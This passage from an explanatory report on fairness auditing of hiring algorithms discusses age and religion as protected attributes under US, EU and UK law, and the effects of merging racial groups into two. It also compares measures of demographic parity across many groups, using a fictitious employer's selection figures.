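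Some states also protect workers from discrimination for being too young. New Jersey's Supreme Court held in 1999 that a bank vice-president who said his employer considered him too young at 25 could sue under state law. An employer there needs a constraint that limits disparities against younger workers as well as older ones.

### Age in European law

The European Union's Employment Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits age discrimination at work and has no minimum age. In *Kücükdeveci* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a German rule that excluded years worked before age 25 from the calculation of notice periods. A symmetric constraint therefore matches EU law in protecting both younger and older workers.

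It wrongly treats every gap as a fault. The directive lets countries allow even openly different treatment by age if it serves a legitimate aim, such as training young people, and the means are appropriate and necessary. It also allows genuine occupational requirements. In 2010 the Court of Justice accepted a maximum recruitment age of 30 for German firefighters, who need exceptional strength for years after joining. In 2014 it rejected the same limit for local police in Oviedo, Spain, because their work was less physically demanding. A formula that contains only ages and selection rates could not distinguish these two cases.

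Indirect discrimination has a similar test. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) points out that the test in EU law is whether a practice would put people at a particular disadvantage, so an employer can check a system before anyone has suffered harm. A disparity found this way is a reason to look for a justification, but it does not settle whether the practice is lawful. For example, an apprenticeship scheme that takes mostly school-leavers might miss parity by 40 points and still be lawful.

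British law also accepts the bands that the Third Circuit ruled out, because the Equality Act 2010 defines an age group as any age or range of ages. In *Homer* (2012), a 61-year-old legal adviser could not reach the top pay grade without a law degree, which he could not finish before retiring at 65. The UK Supreme Court agreed that the rule put people between 60 and 65 at a disadvantage, and sent the case back for a decision on whether the employer could justify it. An employer that checks only "60 and over" could miss a disadvantage to people between 60 and 65 if it treats people past retirement age more favourably.

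### Letting the data choose the cut points

Where the law fixes no cut point, ten-year bands are only a habit. Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, propose choosing the groups so that their treatment differs as much as possible. The user decides how many groups to have, and the method looks for the cut points that maximise

V = Σₖ wₖ (rₖ − r)²

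where wₖ is the share of applicants in group k, rₖ is that group's selection rate, and r is the overall rate. V is large when big groups have rates far from the average. With two groups, it equals the two shares multiplied together and then by the square of the gap.

Cuts are allowed only between the employer's bands. With rates in percentage points, V is 0.1 for a cut at 40, 10.9 at 50 and 5.7 at 60. The gap is widest at 60, but only 4% of applicants are that old, so V is highest at 50 and the method cuts there. If the employer asks for three groups, the best cuts are 40 and 50, which separate out people in their forties, who did better than everyone else.

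Shilova and colleagues tested the method on skin tone in two collections of face photographs. For a given model, the groups it found were stable across both collections, and adjusting the model's scores group by group made them fairer with little loss of accuracy. The mathematics works for any continuous attribute, but these results are for skin tone, not age.

Choosing age groups after looking at the results also makes the usual significance tests unreliable, a problem the Third Circuit discussed in *Karlo*. Searching for groups this way tends to find gaps that are partly due to chance. The employer could avoid this by choosing its cut points on last year's applicants and testing them on this year's.

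*Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues, 2026) divides a feature other than the protected attribute, such as income, into bins that each contain the protected groups in the same proportions as the whole dataset. In its example, 16 people are ordered by income, eight from a blue group and eight from a red one. Four bins of equal size would put three red people and one blue person in the lowest-income bin. The method instead cuts only where blue people make up half of everyone counted so far, which happens after the 6th, 8th, 12th and 14th person. Cutting at the first three of these points gives four balanced bins of six, two, four and four people.

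For age, the relevant feature might be years of experience. An employer that sorts applicants into "junior" and "senior" by experience has largely sorted them by age, and balanced bins would prevent that. But the applicants with the least experience are nearly all young, so the running share of older people may not reach its overall value until the end of the list. In that case no balanced binning exists, and Asudeh and colleagues offer a version that allows limited imbalance. Exact balance is even harder with more groups, because every group's running share has to match its overall share at the same cutoff.

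### Measuring age without groups

Measuring how strongly the decision depends on age avoids the need for cut points. Ordinary correlation is a poor choice because it captures only linear relationships. If every applicant is assigned the midpoint of their age band (25, 35 and so on), the correlation between age and selection is only −0.03, because selection rates rise until the forties and then fall.

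The Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi coefficient, or HGR, avoids this. It is the highest correlation possible between any transformation of age and any transformation of the decision, and it is zero only if age and the decision are independent. For a yes-or-no decision, its square is V divided by r(1 − r), where V is computed with a separate group for each age and with rates as fractions. The employer's five bands give about 0.09.

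In data where people over 60 are selected at little more than half the rate of everyone else, HGR is only 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shilova and colleagues criticise HGR and a modified form of it, Generalized Disparate Impact, for measuring overall dependence without showing which groups are disadvantaged. HGR also has no sign, so an employer that favoured older people would get the same value as one that favoured younger people to the same extent, though the ADEA forbids only the second.

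Sampling error is also a problem. If the employer used a separate group for each of 50 ages, chance alone would produce an HGR of about 0.07 even if selection had nothing to do with age. In practice, estimates need some smoothing across neighbouring ages, and someone again has to choose how much.

The Third Circuit mentions two other options that keep age continuous. Logistic regression estimates how the odds of selection change with age, and proportional hazards models estimate how the risk of an event such as dismissal changes with age. Both show whether outcomes improve or worsen as age rises, which suits the ADEA. In their simplest form they assume a steady trend, so the employer would need to add a term that lets the trend vary across ages. A sensible compromise is to use one of these models to see the overall pattern and then report selection rates at a few age cutoffs fixed beforehand.

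### What counts as a religion

Religion is harder to define than age. US employment law protects all aspects of religious practice and belief without listing which religions count. The EEOC's guidelines extend this to moral or ethical beliefs that a person holds as strongly as others hold traditional religious views, a standard from Supreme Court cases about conscientious objectors to military service. A belief can qualify even if no organised group shares it. Non-belief also qualifies. In 1975 a federal appeals court ruled for an atheist who had left a job at a savings and loan company because its compulsory staff meetings opened with prayer.

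In Great Britain, the Equality Act protects religion, philosophical belief and the lack of either. *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), a case about an executive's belief in man-made climate change, set out the test for a philosophical belief:

- The person genuinely holds it.
- It is a belief, and not just an opinion based on the information available at present.
- It concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
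- It has a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance.
- It is worthy of respect in a democratic society, and compatible with human dignity and the fundamental rights of others.

Employment tribunals have since decided that ethical veganism passed the test and that one claimant's vegetarianism did not. The employer can't list every group when it designs its form, because a tribunal may add another later.

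In practice, the employer would borrow a short list of religions. The 2021 census of England and Wales offered "no religion", six named religions and a space to write in any other. Such lists are usable, but people within each group differ widely. For example, 5,000 of the employer's applicants might be Christians, including 20 Seventh-day Adventists, who do not work on Saturdays. If the software rejected everyone unavailable on Saturdays, it might turn away six Adventists it would otherwise have selected, which would lower the selection rate for Christians by about a tenth of a percentage point.

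The law deals with this problem mainly by considering individual cases. US employers must make reasonable adjustments for an employee's or applicant's religious practice unless the burden would be too great. Equal selection rates for Christians, Muslims and Hindus would not show whether an employer had done so.

Employers often have no selection rates to compare for religion because they haven't asked applicants about it. The EEO-1 form has no question on religion, and federal law bars the US census from requiring anyone to answer one. Religion is also largely missing from the datasets that fairness researchers use. Where employers do ask, people can decline, and those who decline may differ from those who answer. Suppose 120 applicants say they are Muslim and the employer selects 30 of them, or 25%. If another 80 Muslims left the question blank, the rate for all 200 could be anywhere from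 15% to 55%.

### Two groups by law in Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland is the exception. For decades, Catholic men there were more than twice as likely as Protestant men to be unemployed, and since 1990 the law has required employers to monitor the religious make-up of their workforce. Private employers must register with the Equality Commission, the public body in charge, once they have more than ten employees working at least 16 hours a week. They report every year on employees and applicants, and every three years they must review whether both communities have fair participation.

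The form records whether people have a Protestant or Roman Catholic community background, or neither, rather than what they believe. If someone doesn't answer, the employer may work out their background from other information, such as the school they attended. An atheist with Catholic parents therefore usually counts as Catholic. This suits a law against sectarian discrimination, because a prejudiced manager would react to the same clues.

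This makes religion almost as convenient to work with as sex, because there are two large groups, one gap between them, and hardly any missing data. But the measure leaves out a growing part of the population. In the 2021 census, 17.4% of people in Northern Ireland said they had no religion. Counting those people under the religion they were brought up in, if they had one, reduced the figure to 9.3%. Another 1.5% belonged to, or had grown up in, a religion other than Christianity.

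A hypothetical Belfast employer has 450 Protestant and 450 Catholic applicants and selects 135 from each community, or 30%. It also has 100 applicants from neither community, including Muslims, Hindus and lifelong atheists, and selects 15 of them, or 15%. The law also forbids discrimination against these applicants, but a review of the Protestant and Catholic shares would not reveal it. The employer also could not tell which of the smaller groups were affected, because its form puts them all in one category.

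### Permission to record religion in the EU

Before choosing groups, an employer in the EU has to establish whether it may process the data at all. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal religious or philosophical beliefs, racial or ethnic origin, health and other sensitive matters, unless a listed exception applies. Grazioso and colleagues note that Article 9 does not cover sex or age. This is one reason a company may have a working constraint for women and men but no lawful way to extend it to religion or race.

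Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, but it has to be freely given, and applicants may well feel that they can't refuse a possible employer. Guessing religion from names doesn't avoid the rule either, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that Article 9 also covers data that reveal a sensitive characteristic indirectly.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 created a narrow exception for detecting and correcting bias, at first only for providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced that provision, Article 10(5), with a broader Article 4a. The exception now also covers deployers, the organisations that use a system, and AI systems and models that are not high-risk. The regulation declares bias detection a substantial public interest, which is one of the grounds Article 9 of the GDPR accepts.

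An organisation may process the data only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must limit reuse, pseudonymise the data, control and document who sees them, and keep them from other parties. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Its records must explain why it needed them. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for the strict necessity test to stay when the change was still a proposal, according to the National Law Review, and the final version kept it.

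Two of these conditions are hard to reconcile with the way companies buy hiring software. The vendor usually holds the model, while applicants' data stays with the employer. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop the employer from giving its applicants' religions to the vendor, so one of them would have to run the whole test alone. The duty to delete also makes it hard to compare individual records from one year to the next, though the employer could keep totals that no longer identify anyone.

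The new exception in Article 4a gives deployers permission but doesn't require them to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to examine their data for bias, which will apply to hiring systems from December 2, 2027. Applicants don't have to state their religion, and the employer still has to choose the groups. Each finer distinction, such as asking Muslims whether they are Sunni or Shia, would have to be justified separately as strictly necessary.

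## What happens when many groups are merged into two

An employer that has settled on six racial groups may still have software built for two. The easiest fix is binarization, which reduces the attribute to two groups in the data. The employer can merge groups (comparing White applicants with everyone else) or drop them (deleting the records of everyone who is neither Black nor White). The two-group constraint can then be applied unchanged.

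Common tools encourage merging. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) note in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* that AI Fairness 360, IBM's fairness toolkit, codes race as White and non-White for the many algorithms that accept only two groups. They found that only 16 of 26 popular papers proposing fairness algorithms had a method that could handle more than two. Some fairness measures also merge groups. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) lists several ways to extend demographic parity to many groups, the first of which is the gap between one privileged group and all the others combined.

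### What the merged rate hides

The fictitious employer selected 1,800 of its 6,000 White applicants, or 30%, and 1,070 of its 4,000 other applicants, or 26.75%. The impact ratio is 0.89, the same as for women, and passes the four-fifths rule. An employer satisfied with its results by sex would see no reason to worry about race.

The separate rates are less reassuring. The Native American rate is only 0.67 of the White rate and the Black rate is 0.80 of it, while the Asian rate is 1.13 times as high. Without the Asian applicants, the merged rate would be 25.2%. A merged rate is a weighted average,

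r(M) = Σ wₐ r(a)

where wₐ is group a's share of the merged group M. For the employer's Hispanic, Black, Asian, multiracial and Native American applicants, in that order, this gives

0.45 × 26 + 0.325 × 24 + 0.175 × 34 + 0.0375 × 28 + 0.0125 × 20 = 26.75

Native American applicants have a weight of only 1.25% in the merged rate. If the employer had rejected all 50 of them, the merged rate would have fallen to 26.5% and the impact ratio to 0.88. Merging can also hide low selection rates for larger groups. If the employer had selected 110 fewer Black applicants, their rate would have fallen to 15.5%, about half the White rate, and the merged ratio would still have been 0.80.

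A merged group's selection rate is a weighted average of the rates of the groups in it, so merging can shrink the largest gap in selection rates or leave it unchanged, but never widen it. If the employer fails the four-fifths rule with two merged groups, it must also fail with six, but passing with two is only weak evidence that it would pass with six. Six groups can be sorted into two in 31 ways, and the employer passes under 30 of them, failing only when it compares Native American applicants with everyone else. With all six groups kept separate, three have selection rates below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

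(Merging outcomes is less predictable. Grazioso and colleagues reduced three outcomes for students, namely dropping out, staying enrolled and graduating, to one outcome against the rest. Across their experiments, this kind of merging mostly understated disparities, by up to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in some cases it overstated them, by up to 0.16.)

The same loss of detail occurs in real data. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) reports that the measured parity gap on the Adult income data rose as people were divided more finely by gender, race and age. Some of that rise is probably due to chance, because very small groups often have extreme rates.

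*Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger evidence, using 418,000 visits to a Boston emergency department and correcting for the number of comparisons. The study tested how well risk scores predicted outcomes such as hospital admission, first for four broad racial groups and then for 26 detailed ones. Performance often varied more within the broad groups than between them. On all three outcomes, the scores trained on the hospital's own data performed significantly worse for Brazilian patients, whom the hospital codes as White, than for White patients overall. The employer's six groups are therefore already mergers of smaller groups, and merging them into two makes the problem worse.

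Merging also requires deciding who belongs in which of the two groups. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each protected attribute, including race, divides people into a favoured and an unfavoured group. The employer's Asian applicants fit neither group well, because they belong to a minority but have the highest selection rate. Similarly, in mortgage data, *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* (2024) found predictions biased against non-White people in one two-way split and against non-Asian people in another.

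### What dropping groups does

If the employer keeps only its Black and White applicants, the impact ratio is 24 / 30, or 0.80, and the analysis leaves out 2,700 people. One advantage of dropping groups over merging them is that each remaining rate is correct for the people it describes, so nobody can mistake the Black rate for the Native American rate.

A system trained on the reduced data will still have to assess applicants from the groups the employer deleted. When Wang and colleagues left the "Other" racial group out of training, two of their five fairness algorithms could not make predictions for anyone in that group. The remaining three made predictions without training on any of that group's records.

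### Satisfying a merged constraint without helping the worst-off group

So far the merged groups have served only to measure disparities. Suppose the employer now enforces demographic parity between White applicants and everyone else, while keeping its total of 2,870 interviews. Both rates must be 28.7%, so it has to move 78 places from White applicants to the others. The constraint does not specify which others. Here is what happens if all 78 places go to Asian applicants:

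| Group | Rate before | Rate after | Impact ratio before | Impact ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 30.0% | 28.7% | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Hispanic | 26.0% | 26.0% | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Black | 24.0% | 24.0% | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Asian | 34.0% | 45.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two or more races | 28.0% | 28.0% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Native American | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0.59 | 0.44 |

The employer now satisfies its two-group constraint perfectly. But the largest gap between racial groups has grown from 14 points to 25, and every group except Asian applicants is below the four-fifths threshold.

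This is the worst case, and ordinary software would probably not produce it. A more typical method would lower the cutoff score for everyone who isn't White. If scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, about 35 of the places would go to Hispanic applicants, 24 to Black applicants, 15 to Asian applicants, three to people of two or more races and one to a Native American applicant. The Asian rate would rise to 36.1% and the Native American rate to 22%. That is still a gap of 14 points, so the employer would have adopted a fairness constraint without reducing its largest disparity.

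Grazioso and colleagues describe a related problem, which Michael Kearns and colleagues called fairness gerrymandering, in which a classifier satisfies parity for race and for sex separately but treats a combination of the two, such as Black women, much worse. When racial groups are merged, a classifier can likewise satisfy parity between the merged groups but treat one of the original groups much worse.

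### How often researchers binarize race

The most thorough count comes from Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*. They examined 142 publications that tested fair classification on 36 tabular datasets, and counted each publication's use of a dataset as one experiment, for a total of 280. For each experiment, they searched the article, its appendices and any available code to find out which attributes the researchers had protected and how they had prepared the data.

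The first gap they found, which arises before any groups are merged, is that datasets and experiments leave out some protected attributes. All eight legal sources they consulted, from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to EU hiring law, protect religion, yet none of the 36 datasets recorded it. Three datasets recorded disability or health, but no experiment used either as a protected attribute.

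To see what researchers do with an attribute that the data do contain, Simson and colleagues looked at race in COMPAS. This is a dataset about defendants in Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica built to investigate a risk-assessment tool of the same name. It has six racial categories: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American and Other. Of the 69 publications that used COMPAS, 59 gave enough information to reconstruct how they had handled race:

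| Handling of race | Publications |
|---|---|
| Dropped some groups | 38 |
| Merged some groups | 20 |
| Kept all the data as they were | 1 |

In 53 of the 59 publications, only two groups were left. The most common choice was to keep Black and White defendants and delete everyone else. Asian and Native American defendants remained separate groups in only one publication, the one that kept all the data.

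Simson and colleagues speculate that researchers merge groups into two partly because many methods are easier to use that way, and partly because it makes methods simpler to compare. Their figures describe published research, and they did not interview practitioners, so the figures cannot show how many companies do the same. But companies often take their methods from this research, and testing a method only on Black and White defendants provides no evidence about how it performs with six groups.

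### The bank-marketing experiment

Their other case study tests whether such choices affect which model looks fairest. It uses records of a Portuguese bank's telephone campaign to predict whether a client will open a long-term deposit. Nine publications in the collection had used these data. Between them, they used two versions of the dataset, chose age, job or marital status as the protected attribute, and divided age into two groups in three ways, which made seven distinct combinations.

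One way of dividing age put people between 25 and 60 in one group and everyone younger or older in the other. Using the fictitious employer's nearest age bands, the selection rate would be 29.7% for applicants aged 30 to 59 and 26.7% for everyone else. The ratio of 0.90 looks fine, but only because the 400 applicants aged 60 or over, whose rate is 17%, are merged with 3,000 applicants under 30.

Simson and colleagues trained 13 models under each of the seven combinations. They ranked the models on performance by F1 score, a standard accuracy measure, and on fairness by the largest gap in equalized odds, then compared the rankings across combinations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order never changed, and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. The mean correlation was 0.747 for performance and 0.04 for fairness. In one comparison, the second-fairest model under one combination was the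 second-least fair under another.

The figure of 0.04 does not isolate the effect of binarization, because some combinations differ in the protected attribute itself, and a model can be fair by age and unfair by marital status. The models also differed less in fairness than in performance, by 0.10 on average against 0.20, so chance could more easily reorder them by fairness. Rankings by demographic parity were more stable than those by equalized odds. The experiment does establish that naming the bank data as the test data gives too little information to support a claim that one model is fairer than another. Simson and colleagues repeated the test with algorithms designed for fairness and found those rankings unstable too.

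### Whether practice has changed since 2021

The main collection ends in June 2021. Simson and colleagues later checked fairness articles from two major conferences in 2023 and found mostly the same datasets and protected attributes. Religion was still absent. The check did not cover how researchers merged or dropped groups, so it can't show whether binarization had become less common.

Some recent work still reduces protected attributes to two groups. In *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), Simson, Fabris and colleagues assembled 44 datasets and compared seven well-known fairness methods on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. They had criticised binarization the year before, but to meet the input requirements of all seven methods they had to convert the data to two groups, by default a majority and a minority. *FairFLRep* (2025), which presents a way to repair unfair neural networks,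 defines the protected attribute as two-valued and gives race as an example. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review, considers only one two-valued attribute "for simplicity" and says that most results extend naturally. The 2024 article had urged reviewers to question such assurances.

Other researchers now run tests with more than two groups. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026) re-examined a method for fairly predicting connections in a network, using up to ten age groups. The method's inventors had said it could handle more than two groups but had not tried it. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) audited the Adult data with four racial groups, although it placed American Indian people in "Other". Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, kept all six racial groups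 in COMPAS. Without a new count, nobody can tell whether researchers now more often merge groups or keep them separate.

### When merging is defensible

The best argument for merging is statistical power, the ability to detect a real difference. The employer's gap of 3.25 points between White applicants and everyone else is about 3.5 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap between White and Native American applicants is larger, at 10 points, but it is only about 1.5 standard errors because it is based on 50 people. An employer that refuses to merge groups may find large differences and be unable to tell which are real. Narla's experiments illustrate the problem. A fairness constraint failed to reduce the disparity in five of the 14 cases that started with a large one, and all five results reversed when Narla either set a minimum group size or fitted the decision thresholds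 on separate data.

Still, the merged test gains its power by comparing White applicants with everyone else combined. It provides good evidence that applicants who aren't White do worse on average, but almost none about Native American applicants in particular.

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) is a good model of how to merge groups openly. It combines all participants who did not identify as White and explains that there were few from each minority. It also reports results separately for White, Asian, Black and other participants, so readers can check whether the merged groups held similar views. Asian participants' opinions of an algorithm that favoured disadvantaged groups were closer to those of Black participants than to those of White participants, which gives some support to the merger.

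Some researchers have since split groups they had merged. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) re-examines a model of COVID-19 risk that the same team had previously assessed for White patients, Black patients and everyone else. The team was able to report on finer groups by using data from 8,449 other patients in the same health system.

Privacy can also justify merging groups, mainly in the results an employer publishes. If the employer divides its results by office and job as well as race, some rows will contain only one person, and a selection rate of 0% or 100% reveals what happened to them. Merging those rows in the public table protects people, and the employer can still analyse the full data internally. Merging does little to solve the European data protection problem, because the employer has already processed sensitive data by collecting the answers.

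Sometimes the legal question concerns two groups. If a Black applicant complains of indirect discrimination under EU law, the comparison is with other people, so it can make sense to merge everyone else into one group, which keeps the rate for Black applicants separate. Merging Black applicants with Asian and Hispanic ones would be a mistake, because the combined rate wouldn't show how Black applicants fared. The law also concerns two groups in Northern Ireland's reviews of Protestant and Catholic employment. The US four-fifths rule, by contrast, applies to every racial group.

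Merging groups is easier to defend when training a model than when evaluating it. Wang and colleagues trained algorithms on US census data, treating Asian people and Pacific Islanders as one group, as two, or as more than ten, such as Hmong and Cambodian, but always measured fairness across the detailed groups. Training with the most detailed labels did not always give the fairest result. On one task, predicting long journeys to work, the fairest result came from an algorithm trained with two groups, possibly because a model can overfit, or learn accidental patterns, when groups are very small.

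Wang and colleagues found no single rule that predicted which level of detail would work best, so they recommend trying several. They make an exception for methods that adjust a finished model's decisions group by group, which are more likely to benefit from finer groups because they usually learn only one or two numbers per group, such as a cutoff score. For evaluation, they advise using the finest groups available, with error bars for the small ones, and also reporting results for the larger groups. Under this advice, the employer could train with two groups, White applicants and everyone else, if that worked best, and then check the selection rates of all six groups.

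## Choosing a measure of balance across many groups

An employer that keeps all six racial groups separate has six selection rates, but it usually still needs one number to set a limit in its software or track progress from year to year. For women and men, that number is the difference between their rates. Subtracting one rate from the other settles both what to compare each group with and how to combine the comparisons. With six groups, the employer has to make those two choices itself. Depending on what it chooses, the disparity in the same 2,870 selections can be 14 or 2.3 percentage points.

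### What to compare each group with

The employer can compare a group's selection rate with the rate of every other group in turn, of a fixed reference group, of everyone else, of the whole applicant pool, or of the group with the highest rate. Here are the differences in percentage points, leaving out the 15 separate pairs:

| Group | Minus White rate (30%) | Minus rate of everyone else | Minus overall rate (28.7%) | Minus highest rate (34%) |
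|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | +3.3 | +1.3 | −4.0 |
| Hispanic | −4.0 | −3.3 | −2.7 | −8.0 |
| Black | −6.0 | −5.4 | −4.7 | −10.0 |
| Asian | +4.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 | 0 |
| Two or more races | −2.0 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −6.0 |
| Native American | −10.0 | −8.7 | −8.7 | −14.0 |

Black applicants are 4.7 points behind by one comparison and 10 points behind by another. With ratios, as the first section showed, the choice determines whether the employer passes the four-fifths rule for this group: the ratio is 0.80 against White applicants and 0.71 against Asian applicants. (Which comparison the law requires is a matter for the later section on audits.)

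The overall rate looks like a neutral choice, but it makes large groups seem closer to everyone else than they are, because a large group pulls the overall rate towards its own. If wₐ is group a's share of the applicants, then

r(a) − r = (1 − wₐ) × (r(a) − r(not a))

White applicants have a 3.25-point lead over everyone else, but only a 1.3-point lead over the pool as a whole, because they make up 60% of it. For Native American applicants, who make up 0.5% of the pool, the two comparisons give almost the same result.

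Using a fixed reference group means choosing which group it should be. Bian and You discuss an objection to treating White people as the only privileged group in American data. The objection is that Asian people have a higher median income, so they may be the privileged group, or there may be two. Bian and You reply that a group's higher income does not show that race caused it. For example, foreign workers in Denmark may earn more than Danes because work permits come with salary requirements, and this would not make them a privileged group. They add that assuming a single privileged group is a useful simplification to start from.

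Having the highest rate is different from being socially privileged, but if the employer compares every group only with White applicants, it does not measure the ten-point gap between Asian and Black applicants. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) avoids this problem by limiting the difference between every pair of groups, and applies the method to predicting incomes in California.

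Their predictions are amounts of money, so each group has a whole distribution of predictions and no single selection rate. They compare two groups percentile by percentile, for example the median prediction for one group with the median for the other. They can limit either the average gap across percentiles or the largest one, so the choice between an average and a maximum arises even with only two groups.

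### How to combine the comparisons

In *Fair Enough* (2023), Han, Baldwin and Cohn show that most ways of combining gaps are cases of one formula, the generalized mean. For n gaps v₁ to vₙ, none of them negative, it is

Mₚ = ((v₁ᵖ + v₂ᵖ + … + vₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary mean. With p = 2 large gaps have more influence, and as p grows the result approaches the largest gap. For the six distances from the overall rate, the employer gets 3.9 points with p = 1, 4.7 with p = 2 and 8.7 for the maximum. It can also weight each distance by the group's share of applicants:

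Σₐ wₐ |r(a) − r| = 2.3 points

Variance is a close relative of the p = 2 case. It comes out in squared percentage points, which are hard to interpret, so people often take its square root, the standard deviation. *HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests for language models, reports both the standard deviation across groups and the largest deviation from the overall score on its legal task, but only the standard deviation counts towards the final score. The employer's figures would be 4.4 and 8.7 points. (This standard deviation is the spread around 27%, the plain average of the six rates, which differs from the overall rate because it gives 50 people as much weight as 6,000.)

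Bian and You offer a catalogue of four ways to extend demographic parity beyond two groups. With White applicants as the privileged group, they are:

- DP₁ = |r(not White) − r(White)|
- DP₂ = the mean of |r(a) − r(White)| over the other groups
- DP₃ = the mean of |r(not a) − r(a)| over all groups
- DP₄ = the mean of |r(a) − r(b)| over all pairs of groups

For women and men, all four measures equal 3.4 points. For race, they are 3.25, 5.2, 4.5 and 6.0 points. DP₁ is the merged comparison from the previous section and has the same faults. DP₂ is formally an expected value, so someone could reasonably weight it by group size and get 4.65 points. None of the four takes a maximum, so none is close to the 14-point gap between Asian and Native American applicants.

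In experiments on five datasets, Bian and You found that the versions did not all correlate with changes in a model's performance in the same way, so a researcher's conclusions could depend on which version they picked. The versions that treat groups separately also took longer to compute, although this hardly matters with six groups.

Averaging ratios is riskier than averaging differences. Bian and You's appendix extends the impact ratio along the same lines, and the second version averages each group's ratio to the White rate. The employer's ratios are 0.87, 0.80, 1.13, 0.93 and 0.67, and their mean is 0.88. The high ratio for Asian applicants (1.13) offsets the low one for Native American applicants (0.67), so the employer appears to pass the four-fifths rule comfortably.

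The fourth version averages the ratios for all pairs, taking each pair in both directions, so it can never be below 1. If one group's rate is half another's, the two ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their mean is 1.25. The employer's figure is 1.03. Since the original measure treats higher values as fairer, a larger disparity would look like an improvement. Dividing the lower rate by the higher one in each pair before averaging, or taking the smallest ratio, avoids this problem.

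### How the measures respond to changes

A good way to choose between measures is to change the employer's data and see what happens to each of them. Consider four separate changes:

- **Split:** the employer divides its White applicants into two groups of 3,000, each with a selection rate of 30%. No decision changes.
- **Exclusion:** it rejects all 50 Native American applicants and gives their ten interviews to White applicants.
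- **Transfer:** it takes 39 interviews from Black applicants and gives them to White applicants, which lowers the Black rate to 21%.
- **Cancellation:** it cancels 28 interviews with Asian applicants and gives them to nobody, which lowers the Asian rate to 30%.

| Measure (points) | Now | Split | Exclusion | Transfer | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap between two groups | 14.0 | 14.0 | 34.0 | 14.0 | 10.0 |
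| Mean gap over all pairs (DP₄) | 6.0 | 5.5 | 12.7 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| Mean distance from overall rate | 3.9 | 3.5 | 7.3 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Same, weighted by group size | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Lowest selection rate (%) | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Splitting the White applicants into two groups lowers the unweighted mean, because their rate is close to the overall one and the second group adds another small distance. This is a weakness of the measure, since an employer could improve its figures without changing whom it interviews. Merging groups can never widen the largest gap, so splitting one can never narrow it. Splitting a group can never lower the size-weighted mean either. Both measures can rise, and they should if the split reveals a real difference. For example, dividing the Asian applicants into the Indian and Korean groups described earlier raises the largest gap from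 14 points to 20 and the size-weighted mean from 2.3 to 2.5.

The exclusion is the most serious change in the table, but it barely moves the size-weighted mean. The transfer raises that mean by a third, more than any other measure, because Black and White applicants are two of the larger groups. The largest gap stays at 14 points because neither group has the highest or lowest rate, and it would stay there for any change among the middle groups that kept their rates between 20% and 34%.

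The cancellation improves every measure of disparity, though no applicant gains anything from it. Only the lowest selection rate stays the same.

None of the disparity measures shows who is worse off, because each uses absolute values. In DP₂, the four-point lead of Asian applicants over White applicants counts as much as the four-point shortfall of Hispanic applicants. The simplest fix is to name the groups along with the number, as in "14 points, between Asian and Native American applicants". An employer concerned only with disadvantage could also count only shortfalls, as the one-sided constraint for age does.

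### Weighting by group size

The best-known use of size weighting comes from Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. They wanted parity for a huge collection of groups, including every combination of protected attributes. Their definition requires, for every group a in the collection,

wₐ × |r(a) − r| ≤ γ

where γ is the tolerance. For the employer, the left-hand side is 0.0078 for White applicants, 0.0061 for Black applicants and 0.0004 for Native American applicants.

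Multiplying these numbers by the 10,000 applicants converts them to interviews. White applicants have 78 more interviews than they would under parity, Black applicants have 61 fewer, and Native American applicants have about four fewer. The size-weighted measure therefore counts how many decisions differ from parity, while an unweighted gap measures how much an individual's chances differ. The Native American shortfall is tiny when weighted by group size but the largest of all when unweighted.

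If the employer sets γ at 0.005, White and Black applicants exceed the limit. Native American applicants cannot exceed it, because even selecting or rejecting all 50 would give a product below 0.004. Lowering γ is not practical, because keeping the Native American rate within five percentage points of the overall rate would require a γ of 0.00025, which would also hold the White rate to within 0.04 points, or two or three applicants.

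Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows a system to ignore very small groups, which they consider statistically necessary. The Native American rate has a standard error of about 5.7 points, but multiplying by 0.005 reduces this to 0.03 points. Weighting thus lets them guarantee accurate estimates for every group in a large collection at once. Without some restriction, a critic could also accuse any imperfect system of unfairness by defining a group as everyone it had misjudged.

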